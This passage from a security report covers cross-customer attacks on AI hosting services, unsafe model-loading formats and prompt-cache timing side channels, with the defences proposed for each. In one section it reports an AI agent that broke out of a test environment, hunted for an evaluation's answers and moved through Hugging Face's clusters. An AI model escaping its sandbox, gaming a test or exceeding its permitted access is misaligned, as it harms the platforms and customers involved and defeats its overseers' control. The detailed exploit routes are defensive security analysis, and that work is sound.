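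None of the designs protects the bank's own data, because the malicious image was running as the bank's job from the start. Trend Micro recommends scanning images and blocking dangerous ones before they run. The bank can go further and permit only images its staff have built or reviewed. The cloud company cannot impose this rule if its business is running whatever images customers bring.

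## Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core: one customer's model reaching another's data

Customers can run code on a cloud company's machines without supplying a container image, because hosting services let them upload a model, a demonstration or a training job and then start the container for them. In 2024 Wiz showed that such uploads could give access to other customers' data on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. The companies fixed the flaws, but an intruder got into Hugging Face in a similar way in July 2026.

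### Why an upload is a program

The three services accept different kinds of upload, and each kind can contain code. Hugging Face is best known as a site for publishing models and datasets, but it also runs models so that visitors can try them. Many are PyTorch models saved as pickle files, which can call functions as they load. Hugging Face's Spaces service, which hosts demonstration apps, takes a Dockerfile, a list of commands for building a container image. Replicate runs models for software developers, who use a tool called Cog to package each one into a container image with its libraries and a small web server. SAP AI Core, from the business-software company SAP, takes a file describing a training job, and the job can run any program.

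In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) describe much of the company's business as "taking code from users" and running it in production. An attacker who signs up as a customer can therefore run code without exploiting anything, so other customers' safety depends on what that code can reach.

### Hugging Face: a machine's identity and a shared registry

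Wiz's researchers copied a well-known language model, altered its pickle file and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scans pickle files and warns about suspicious ones, but at the time it still ran models it had flagged, because so many people used the format.

The altered model ran in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. From inside its container, the researchers queried the metadata service and obtained the identity of the container's node. A node has wider permissions than a customer's model because it has to start and supervise many containers. The researchers used those permissions to read stored credentials and showed that they could move further into the cluster. Wiz's record of the incident lists other customers' models, Spaces and datasets as within reach. Its main recommendation was IMDSv2 with a hop limit, which would have stopped the container from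 obtaining the node's identity.

Spaces had a different weakness. Hugging Face isolated the finished apps well, but it also ran customers' commands while building the image, in a less restricted environment. Build machines sent their images to a container registry, from which the platform later fetched them. The registry also held other customers' images, and any build could download or overwrite them. An attacker could, for example, have replaced a clinic's app with an altered copy, which Hugging Face would then have run under the clinic's name.

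Hugging Face announced that it had resolved all the issues but gave few details. It had more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of the platform, and had begun using Wiz's products to check its cloud settings and find vulnerabilities. Wiz was by then supplying the company it had criticised, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

### Replicate: a shared request queue

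Replicate restricted its customers' containers more tightly. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers could not easily escape from their container to its node, and the container had no account for controlling Kubernetes. But Replicate ran a trusted program called director beside each model, which collected customers' requests and returned the results. The model and director had separate containers in one pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes places together and that share a network connection. Code in the model's container could therefore observe director's traffic.

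Director had an unencrypted connection to a Redis database that held a queue of many customers' requests. The database required a password, which the researchers could not find in their pod. But director had already logged in, and their container had enough network privileges to insert commands into the open connection.

The researchers tested this on a request from a second account they owned. They read the prompt and the answer, and showed they could change the answer before it reached the user. An attacker could have done the same to other customers' requests. If a clinic had asked a model to summarise a patient's notes, the attacker could have read the notes and removed an allergy from the summary.

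nickstenning and colleagues explain that Replicate already knew its internal traffic needed encryption. The staff thought the containers' network isolation gave them time to add it, and had missed that director and the model shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after speaking with Wiz and just over two weeks after the first report, they removed the network privileges from all model containers. From 20 February they also encrypted all internal traffic from the models' pods. They found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Neither change gave each customer a separate queue.

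### SAP AI Core: an open internal network

In *SAPwned*, Wiz researchers ran their own code on SAP AI Core as an ordinary training job. SAP relied on a proxy in the same pod as the job to block connections to the internal network. SAP also refused dangerous job settings, such as running as root, but it allowed a job to run under the proxy's user account, which was exempt from the blocking rules.

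Once past the proxy, the researchers found internal services that required no login:

- A logging service disclosed keys to a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' jobs.
- Six file shares held code and training data in folders labelled by customer.
- An outdated service for installing software disclosed keys to SAP's container registry. It also accepted commands to install programs, which gave the researchers full control of the cluster.

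Full control exposed the credentials that customers had stored so their training jobs could fetch data. The researchers' own account held keys to Amazon storage, an SAP database and a registry account, and the researchers retrieved all of these keys in readable form. If a bank had given SAP AI Core a key to its cloud storage, an attacker could have used it to reach the bank's own systems.

SAP took almost four months to repair the flaws. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed keys on 16 February. Twelve days later Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix with two new flaws, and SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz argues that requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

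| Upload | Shared component it reached | Other customers' data at risk | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickled model on Hugging Face | Node identity and cluster credentials | Models, datasets and apps | Stricter separation of the areas where models run |
| Dockerfile on Hugging Face Spaces | Container registry | Images of other customers' apps | Resolved the issue, without giving details |
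| Cog container on Replicate | Request queue | Prompts and results | Fewer network privileges, then encryption |
| Training job on SAP AI Core | File shares, registry keys and cluster control | Code, training data and cloud keys | Fixed all reported flaws and replaced keys |

It is less clear how much of this data the researchers opened. Wiz staff told TechTarget that they had "accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts". The written reports mostly describe what an attacker could have done, and those on Replicate and SAP say that no customer data was compromised.

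### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Wiz's researchers found another route to Replicate's queue. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes how a malicious Cog container escaped to its node, where the researchers found a password for the central Redis database. Replicate had closed the earlier route by removing the containers' network privileges, but neither that change nor encryption could protect a password stored on a machine the attacker controlled.

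Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion into its platform began with a malicious dataset. Two flaws in the platform's automatic processing of uploaded datasets let the intruder run code on a worker. The intruder then took control of the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

The intruder was an AI agent. According to Information Age's *OpenAI rogue AI claims another victim*, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the test's answers and spent about two and a half days in its systems.

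When it disclosed the intrusion, Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It was still investigating whether the agent had reached customers' or partners' data, but had found no evidence of that. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the company closed the two routes, rebuilt the compromised nodes and began replacing credentials. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters will start, and arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes.

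After the first step, this intrusion closely resembled the route Wiz took in 2024. A customer's file ran on a worker, the worker gave access to its node, and the node held credentials that reached much further. Hugging Face had strengthened the areas where models run, but the dataset pipeline also processed untrusted files and needed the same protection.

An attacker can also reach other customers' data without uploading a model. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* describes four flaws in Dify, a platform for building AI applications. On its shared cloud service, attackers could read private chats from other customers' applications and preview their documents. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-41947, has a CVSS score of 9.1.

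The pattern has persisted, and two of the three companies from 2024 have had a second case. These few public cases can't show how common the problem is among hosting services, because most services have never published a test of this kind.

### Safetensors and weights-only loading

A model consists of its weights and its architecture, the sequence of calculations that uses them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes files that hold a complete model from files that hold only part of one, such as the weights. To load a complete model, a library usually has to rebuild program objects from a description in the file, which can let an attacker run code.

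Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only tensors. A header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the raw numbers follow. The file cannot name a function for the loader to call. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited the format. A loader still has to check the declared sizes, as the Ollama flaw showed for another weights format. The file also doesn't contain the model's architecture, which usually comes from a library the user has already installed but sometimes from code that the model's publisher supplies.

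PyTorch offers a compromise called weights-only loading, which vLLM used for prompt embeddings. It still reads pickles, but accepts only tensors and simple values and blocks all other imports.

PyTorch's documentation treated weights-only loading as safe, according to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. Ji'an Zhou, who wrote the advisory, found that a crafted file could run code anyway. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. The flaw exposed users who had followed the official advice and so had little reason to take further precautions.

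### CVE-2026-4372: code from a configuration file

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running published models, had a similar flaw. Some publishers supply their own Python code with a model, and Transformers is supposed to run that code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default.

Each model also comes with a JSON configuration file, which gives details such as the number of layers. Transformers copied every entry in this file into its settings, even when the entry changed a private setting that only the library was meant to change. One private setting determined which code Transformers used for attention, the calculation by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. That setting could refer to code on Hugging Face's site, which Transformers then downloaded and ran without checking `trust_remote_code`. Storing the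 weights as safetensors would not have prevented the attack, which did not use the weights.

MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, the report by Pluto Security, which found the flaw, lists only versions from 4.56.0 to just before 5.3.0. Pluto's range is more useful to operators because the vulnerable code first appeared in 4.56.0. The flaw could be exploited only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels.

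Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in roughly six months. Far fewer people were probably at risk, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems often download the same package many times. Pluto reasonably replies that people install kernels mostly on GPU servers, where an attacker would find the most valuable credentials.

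Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto's report. Transformers now ignores the dangerous private settings and requires the user's consent before running attention code from outside an official collection. The fix relies on a list of forbidden settings, the approach that failed in SGLang's restricted loader. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings.

The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine changes, and the CVE appeared 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. CISA reported no known exploitation in the CVE record, but it did so two days after publication.

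### Tests of loading modes that promise safety

Some developers have tried to store complete models without pickle. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, describes a model's structure in JSON and has a "safe mode" that is on by default. Skops, a format Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models, also uses JSON and requires the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object before loading. Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the code of both by hand and found six flaws that each let a model file run code.

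JSON did not prevent this, because the libraries turned the text back into program objects. Keras model files specified a component for each layer, and Keras did not properly check that the component was a layer. Its developers responded by accepting components only from a few trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. The researchers then found functions inside Keras that an attacker could misuse, including one that switched safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without warning when it loaded models in an older format.

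In two of the Skops flaws, the library checked one part of an object's description and acted on another, much as vLLM checked one interpretation of a web address and fetched another. In the third, a Skops tool for documenting models loaded files in an unsafe, pickle-based format without warning. Keras 3.11.3 and Skops 0.13.0 contain the fixes.

Google's security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, at first declined to fix the flaw in the older format. It told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode a security boundary and that "models are code". Keras's developers then fixed it.

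With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their six exploits to test the four scanners it used. The exploits had been public for several weeks and the researchers had not disguised them. Hugging Face labelled three of them "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished checking the sixth. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so a label such as "Not checked" would have been more accurate. The scanners also marked harmless Keras models as unsafe if they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code. Users who see many such warnings may start to ignore them.

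The team also surveyed 62 people about loading shared models, without telling them the study was about security, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had done so.

| Code shown to participants | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried that the file might run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
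| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both libraries can run code from a file when the protection is off, yet many more participants worried about Keras. The names may explain part of the difference, since turning off a "safe mode" sounds more dangerous than turning off "weights only". The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts, so this small group may not represent developers in general.

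Warnings on a model's page also have limited effect on what developers use. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%), spread over more than 5,000 projects. None of the recurring patterns they extracted from that code included a step to verify where a model came from. Their numbers overstate the danger somewhat, because scanners also flag harmless models and a model's name in a program does not prove that anyone runs the model.

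### Are safe formats enough?

Wiz's researchers got their code onto Hugging Face in a pickled model, so a ban on pickles would have stopped their first attack. Hugging Face considered a ban but decided against it because many people use pickles for tests and low-risk work. It chose to scan and label pickles and promote safetensors, though it did not rule out ending support later. That was reasonable for a site that distributes files, but it is harder to defend for a service that also runs them beside other customers' models. Allowing pickles there for some users' convenience puts other customers' data at risk.

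A ban on model formats that can run code would not have affected the other three attacks of 2024. A Dockerfile is a list of commands, and a Cog container includes its own web server. SAP AI Core's customers pay to run training programs they write themselves, so the service could not work if jobs were prevented from running code. Even a safetensors model needs a program to run it, and many services let customers supply that program.

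Data-only formats can have dangerous features too. According to the security company Elastic, one of the two routes into Hugging Face in 2026 used HDF5, a format for numerical data that lets a file refer to data stored in other files. The agent used these references to read files on the worker.

Another approach is to restrict what a model does while it runs, whatever its format. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, observe that ordinary models make few, predictable requests to the operating system. A model answering questions, for example, rarely needs to start another program. Their tool records the requests during loading, inference and training, and reports any that don't belong in that phase. It caught all 31 demonstration attacks they tried and raised almost no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face.

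These results are promising for a company that downloads other people's models. The method fits a service like SAP AI Core less well, because customers' training programs may legitimately download files, start other programs and contact databases. Such a service has to assume that customers' code is hostile.

### Separating customers inside the platform

Hosting services can design their systems so that hostile code can't reach anything that belongs to someone else, but no single design would have stopped all four of Wiz's 2024 attacks.

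| Defence | Hugging Face model | Hugging Face Spaces | Replicate | SAP AI Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cluster for each customer | Cluster credentials belong to one customer | Little help if clusters share a registry | Little help if clusters share a queue | A takeover exposes one customer's cluster |
| Networks closed by default | Blocks the metadata service | Little help, since builds need the registry | Little help while director and the model share a connection | Blocks the internal services if the job cannot switch off the filter |
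| Short-lived credentials for each job | Stolen credentials soon expire | A build can change only its own image | Director's login gives access to one model's requests | Leaked keys soon expire |
| A queue and registry for each customer | Little help | Other customers' images are out of reach | Other customers' requests are out of reach | Little help, since the keys opened SAP's own registry |

Kubernetes namespaces are a cheaper alternative to separate clusters. They divide one cluster into named areas with their own permissions, which helps against a customer who has only a customer's permissions. Namespaces would have done little against Wiz's researchers at SAP, where the researchers controlled the whole cluster, or at Hugging Face, where the researchers had the identity of a node, which may serve several namespaces.

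In a network that is closed by default, a job can contact only the services on a short list. SAP tried to enforce such a limit, but its filter ran in the customer's own pod, and the customer could bypass it by running a job under the filter's user account. The platform has to enforce the list outside the pod, for example on the node or in the network equipment. Even then, the rules normally apply to a whole pod, so they could not have distinguished Replicate's model from director, which ran in the same pod. Director needed its own pod or an encrypted connection.

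Short-lived credentials work best if they also grant access only to what a job needs. For a bank's two-hour training job, the platform could issue a token that expires after three hours and can only read the bank's training data and write to its model folder. A thief would have at most three hours to use the token and couldn't reach another customer's data with it. But an attacker who controls the node can take the token of every job that runs there, including new jobs. The agent at Hugging Face was active for two and a half days, so expiry alone would not have stopped it. The platform has to remove the intruder before it replaces the credentials, as Hugging Face did.

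Customers can apply the same rule to the keys they give a host. If the bank gives SAP AI Core a key that can only read one folder of training data, a takeover of the service exposes that folder but not the rest of the bank's storage.

If each customer had a separate queue, the clinic's node would hold a password only for the clinic's requests. This would have limited both of Wiz's attacks on Replicate, including the one that began with a container escape. The benefit shrinks if a node runs models for several customers, because an attacker who takes over the node can collect all their passwords. Each customer should therefore also have a separate node, or at least a separate virtual machine.

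A company also needs some of these boundaries between models in its own account. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found flaws in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. If a company's staff had deployed a poisoned public model there, the model could have gained further permissions and copied the company's other models. To prevent that theft, the company would have had to give each model its own narrow credentials, because separate clusters for different customers do not isolate one customer's models from each other.

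Cost limits how far a host can separate its customers. Hugging Face holds more than 2.1 million models and cannot keep a cluster ready for every publisher. It could start a small virtual machine without credentials for each free trial of a model and delete it afterwards. Paying customers with private data have a stronger claim to their own nodes and queues, and their fees can cover the idle time. A registry that restricts each build to its own images costs little, so a host has no good reason to omit it, even for free users.

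## Shared prompt caches: learning another user's prompt from response times

A hosting service can keep its customers' credentials, queues and images separate while still letting the customers share a running model. One customer may then be able to learn what another has asked by timing the server's answers. The attacker needs only ordinary requests that the service permits, not a stolen key or a flaw in an access check. A leak through a by-product of computation, such as the time it takes, is called a side channel.

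### Why a cached prompt gets a faster answer

Before a language model writes the first word of an answer, it must process every token of the prompt. For each token it calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, put the cache's size at roughly a megabyte per token.

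A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it, so prefix caching works only up to the first difference between two prompts. If the first word differs, the server can reuse nothing, even when the rest of the text is the same.

The time saved is large enough to measure. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that on one NVIDIA L40S GPU, a 1,024-token match saved 68 milliseconds and a 4,096-token match saved about 300.

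Suppose a bank and a clinic use the same server, and someone at the bank has a document that may have leaked from the clinic. They send its text to the server and time how long the first word of the answer takes to arrive. A fast answer suggests that somebody else has recently sent the same text, so the document is probably genuine. The test doesn't identify the sender, but since the server has only two customers, it is obviously the clinic. The test also puts the text in the cache, so the attacker can't reliably repeat it until the text is removed, because any answer before then would be fast.

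### PromptPeek

Wu and colleagues went further and recovered text the attacker did not already have. They presented their attack, PromptPeek, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They tested it on SGLang running Llama2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on a single GPU. The attacker was an ordinary customer who knew how SGLang ordered its requests and how the model split text into tokens. The attacker also ran a copy of the same model to generate likely next words.

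PromptPeek relies on the order in which answers return. SGLang's scheduler gave priority to requests that shared more text with the cache, even if the difference was a single token. The attacker sent several guesses among identical filler requests and watched which guess moved ahead in the queue. That guess matched one more token of another user's prompt, so the attacker kept it and started on the next token.

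| Type of prompt | Fully recovered with no prior knowledge | Average guesses per prompt | User's input fully recovered when the template was known | Average guesses per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 2,183 | 997 of 1,000 | 948 |
| Role-playing requests | 120 of 153 | 1,502 | 151 of 153 | 1,234 |
| Fill-in templates from a marketplace | 56 of 180 | 4,843 | 170 of 180 | 3,115 |

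Wu and colleagues report average success rates of 95% with no prior knowledge and 99% with a known template, but they count partial recoveries as successes. For the marketplace templates, they counted the attack as successful on 87% of prompts, but it recovered only 31% of them in full. Partial recovery can still be harmful. One incomplete result included a user's monthly income and regular expenses. In another case, the attacker knew the template of a fitness prompt and needed only 60 guesses to learn the user's sex, age, weight and height.

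The guess counts do not include filler requests. The test server processed up to 16 requests at once, and the attacker needed more than 16 fillers before each round of guesses and more than 16 after it. At one guess per round, 2,183 guesses would need more than 74,000 fillers. An attacker could send far fewer fillers by testing many guesses in each round, but the total number of requests would still be well above the figures in the table.

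Unusual words were the main obstacle. The attacker needed 4,093 guesses for the token "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, but only 24 with some background knowledge. The attack also recovered less text once the server had more than about 200 simulated users, because their requests pushed the victim's prompt out of the cache.

### Why partial matches matter

If a secret has *L* positions and *k* candidates for each, an attacker who can only test complete guesses may have to try all *k* to the power *L* possibilities. If the server confirms each position separately, the attacker needs at most *k* trials per position, or *kL* in total. For a six-digit number with one token per digit, this reduces the maximum from a million trials to 60.

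*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this attack on a commercial service, using the researchers' own second account as the victim. The secret was eight words long, and the attacker had a list of four candidates for each word. Guessing one word at a time took 4 × 8 = 32 guesses instead of the 4⁸ = 65,536 needed to try every combination, and the attacker recovered all eight words. The experiment took 258 requests, mostly because the researchers had to distinguish the victim's cache entries from those created by their own guesses.

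An attacker may need far more guesses if the server reuses only larger pieces of text. vLLM stores its cache in blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and reuses only whole blocks. With four candidates for every token in a block, an attacker would face 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, combinations before the first confirmation. Whole-block reuse protects a form much less, because most of a block may be fixed text that the attacker already knows. If only one token in the block is secret, the attacker has just four combinations to try.

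*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) proposes a low-overhead defence for SGLang: matching cached prompts in units of more than one token. With single-token matching, its simulated attack recovered 91.5% of tokens, using about 119 queries per recovered token.

### Do commercial services share caches between customers?

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times collected this way with 250 for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if the difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

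The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the affected model converts text to numbers for uses such as search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so these 2024 findings may not describe current services.

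Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts in practice. Their timings were too noisy to reveal one extra cached token, and a single wrong token makes every later guess wrong. They also doubted that earlier laboratory attacks were a realistic threat. The attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, for instance, ran without network delays and cleared the cache between measurements.

Sun, Cai and colleagues avoided timing noise by using reported token counts instead of response times. Many providers charge less for cached tokens and report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. This count can precisely reveal a match of a single token.

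Sun and colleagues also show how a gateway can undo a provider's cache isolation. The provider separates caches by account or organisation, but a gateway such as LiteLLM may send all its customers' requests through one provider account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) had investigated this problem at OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway. Sun and colleagues found that one OpenRouter customer could detect another's cached text in all five tests that used OpenRouter's own provider accounts. None of the five tests showed a leak when each customer supplied a separate provider key.

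The researchers tested 24 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter. Twelve had at least one route that leaked, one other had a route that did not leak, and the results for the remaining 11 were inconclusive. The researchers also set up five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate provider key by default, and all five leaked when customers shared a key.

A gateway can't always solve this by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. A gateway with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace, where they share a cache.

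Testing for a known text is therefore a realistic threat on commercial services, but recovering an unknown text is much harder. The eight-word experiment had a short list of candidates, exact token counts and requests that kept reaching the same cache. The researchers had to stop two other live runs when a request missed the cache. Some routes reported cached text only in blocks of 128 tokens, which hides most single-token matches. PromptPeek ran on one GPU, whereas a large provider may send the attacker's requests to a different machine from the victim's.

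### Why hiding the fast answer is not enough

Gu and colleagues suggested that providers could delay answers to cached prompts so that they take as long as answers to uncached ones. Customers would lose the faster answers, but the provider would still save GPU time.

Sun and Xiao showed that this saved time can also reveal the match. When the server skips part of one request, it starts the next requests in the queue sooner. In their test, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 queued requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who sent those 16 requests could detect the match without timing the first request.

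The attacker's "advantage" is the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a vLLM server replaying real traffic at up to half its capacity, a single test of a text of 256 tokens or more had an advantage of at least 0.98. Each test took 20 to 176 requests, depending on the text's length.

The attacker must already have the text, and false alarms matter if few candidate texts are cached. If one candidate in a thousand is cached, the results show only that a positive answer is right at least 14% of the time. Using four servers somewhat reduced the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text, to between 0.60 and 0.71.

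Even learning only whether a text is in the cache can reveal private information. Sun and Xiao built an assistant that retrieved passages from Wikipedia to answer a user's questions. The attacker knew when the user asked a question and tried to identify which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first. The attacker was right 85% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If the passages came from a clinic's treatment guides instead, the attacker could learn which illness the user had asked about.

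### Two flaws in vLLM's cache

vLLM finds reusable blocks by their labels. It calculates each label with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number, from the block's tokens and the label of the block before. Two different texts should almost never get the same label.

CVE-2025-25183 made such collisions easier to arrange. vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is designed for speed, not to withstand deliberate collisions. Before Python 3.12, the calculation began with a value that changed each time the server started. Python 3.12 made that value constant, so an attacker could search in advance for a text with the same label as someone else's prompt. If the attacker's text was cached first, vLLM would use its stored results to answer the other prompt. A clinic's assistant, for example, might follow the attacker's instructions instead of its own. Version 0.7.2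 of vLLM made the starting value unpredictable again. vLLM also offers SHA-256, a hash function with no known practical method for finding collisions.

Customers can also cause a collision through the identifiers they choose. A request to vLLM may include an identifier for a picture or recording so that the server doesn't have to hash the file. If two customers use the same identifier for different files, vLLM uses whichever file arrived first for both. The developers tell customers to choose long random identifiers, but an attacker who learns another customer's identifier can deliberately reuse it. An operator can avoid the problem by having the gateway remove these identifiers, but the server must then hash every file.

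The timing leak in vLLM is tracked as CVE-2025-46570. Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* reproduces the developers' warning that the timing differences were large enough to exploit. vLLM's guidance cites research that distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly with prefixes of only eight tokens. Gu and colleagues did no better than chance on very short prompts, probably because they measured over the internet. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the risk also depends on model size, hardware and server load.

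The official record lists vLLM 0.9.0 as fixed, but that version only added an optional defence called a cache salt. Operators who update without setting a salt still have the leak, just as those who set no list of permitted image sites still have the original SSRF flaw.

### Cache salts and their cost

A salt is an extra value that vLLM includes when it calculates the label of a prompt's first block. Each label depends on the one before, so the salt changes all of them. If two customers have different salts, the same text gets different labels and neither customer can match the other's cache.

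The salt must be secret, because anyone who knows the clinic's salt can send it with their own requests. vLLM recommends 256 random bits instead of a customer's name or account number. It is safest for the gateway to discard any salt in the request and set its own after authenticating the caller.

Sun and colleagues tested this with a gateway connected to OpenAI, where a similar field influences which cache a request reaches. When customers could choose the value, an attacker who copied the victim's value found the victim's text in all three trials. When the gateway instead calculated the value as an HMAC of the customer's identity with a secret key, the attacker failed in all three. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes much the same defence for inference servers, and in its tests the HMAC was the part that stopped the attacks. But OpenAI does not promise that its field controls access,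 so gateway operators should prefer separate provider accounts where they can get enough of them.

Researchers disagree about how much a salt reduces cache reuse. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that full isolation removes most of the benefit of caching. The loss probably depends on the service. Coding agents, for example, put thousands of tokens of identical instructions before each user's request. When Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests with such instructions prepended, full isolation raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times that of a fully shared cache.

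Most of that cost disappears if customers share only the public instructions and the gateway adds the secret value just before the first private token. In the same replay, this raised the cost by 1.7% to 2.5%. The figures are based on typical token prices, not real bills. The operator must also treat everything added while the service runs, such as a retrieved document or a user's name, as private. vLLM's salt cannot be used this way because it applies from the first block.

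Separate servers isolate customers more strongly, which also helps against memory flaws like those in Triton and Ollama. But each server needs its own copy of the model, so a salt is usually the better choice for small customers.

### Selective sharing, delays and rate limits

Some designs try to identify automatically which text is safe to share. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes SafeKV, which, according to *Mirage* (2026), combines a detector for private content with runtime safeguards. *CachePrune* also shares only the parts of a prompt that it classifies as harmless.

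These systems avoid more repeated computation than using a separate salt for each customer, but their privacy depends on how well the detector recognises sensitive text. A sentence about a company's travel plans may look harmless and still reveal a merger. Sun and Xiao also point out that an attacker can detect the use of anything that remains shared. This includes public documents, even when a user's choice of document is private.

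*CacheSolidarity* instead allows the first match between two customers, then marks the text so that later matches are shorter. Sun and Xiao detected the first match with an advantage of about 0.98. The marks also leaked information, because they changed how much of a later request the server could reuse.

Random delays have to be long to work. *Governing the KV Cache* adds noise of about 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao's attack kept an advantage above 0.98 against this noise under load. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on the length of the match. Few chat services could accept the longer delays.

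Rate limits are more useful against an attacker trying to recover a whole prompt. At 60 requests a minute, PromptPeek's 2,183 guesses would take 36 minutes even without fillers. A provider that deletes cached text after five minutes would probably end the attack early. But a test for one known text takes at most a few hundred requests, which an attacker can spread over several accounts. Operators should therefore use rate limits in addition to a salt, not instead of one.

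### GIFT: tracking who owns data on the GPU

A salt works only if the server uses it correctly. An attacker who takes over vLLM can ignore the salts and give one customer's cache to another. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an old vLLM flaw that let the researchers run their own code. The researchers changed the function that finds each request's cache so that it always returned the first user's cache. When test users Alice and Bob introduced themselves to the model, it greeted both as Alice.

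Their defence, GIFT, assumes that an attacker may control the serving software. A small program called the monitor runs in a separate virtual machine and has sole control of the GPUs. A request passes through five steps:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key.
2. vLLM schedules the encrypted request without being able to read it.
3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, moves them to the GPU and records who owns each region of GPU memory.
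4. Before each GPU calculation, the monitor checks which inputs will affect which outputs. It refuses to combine two users' private data, and otherwise records the owner of the result.
5. The monitor encrypts the answer with the owner's key and returns it to vLLM.

In the attack on Alice, the monitor would stop vLLM from combining her cache with Bob's prompt. It also blocks reads from memory with no recorded owner, which protects data left behind by earlier requests.

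An earlier system that tracked data on GPUs slowed programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT avoids most of this delay by recording ownership for whole blocks of memory instead of single bytes. It also uses an advance analysis of how data moves through 29 types of GPU calculation, so the monitor can check the next calculation on the CPU while the GPU is still running the previous one.

GIFT reduced the number of requests that vLLM could handle by at most 4.1%. A second version, GIFT-CC, uses hardware that encrypts data during processing, so that even the cloud provider cannot read users' prompts. GIFT-CC's largest reduction was 10.7%, when the server used speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them.

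The overhead is low, but developers and customers have extra work to do. Developers must analyse each new type of GPU calculation partly by hand, and can only approximate the rules for code they are not allowed to inspect. Customers need software that encrypts their prompts. vLLM must also work without reading the text, so an operator who filters prompts or inserts documents on the server would have to do this in the monitor instead.

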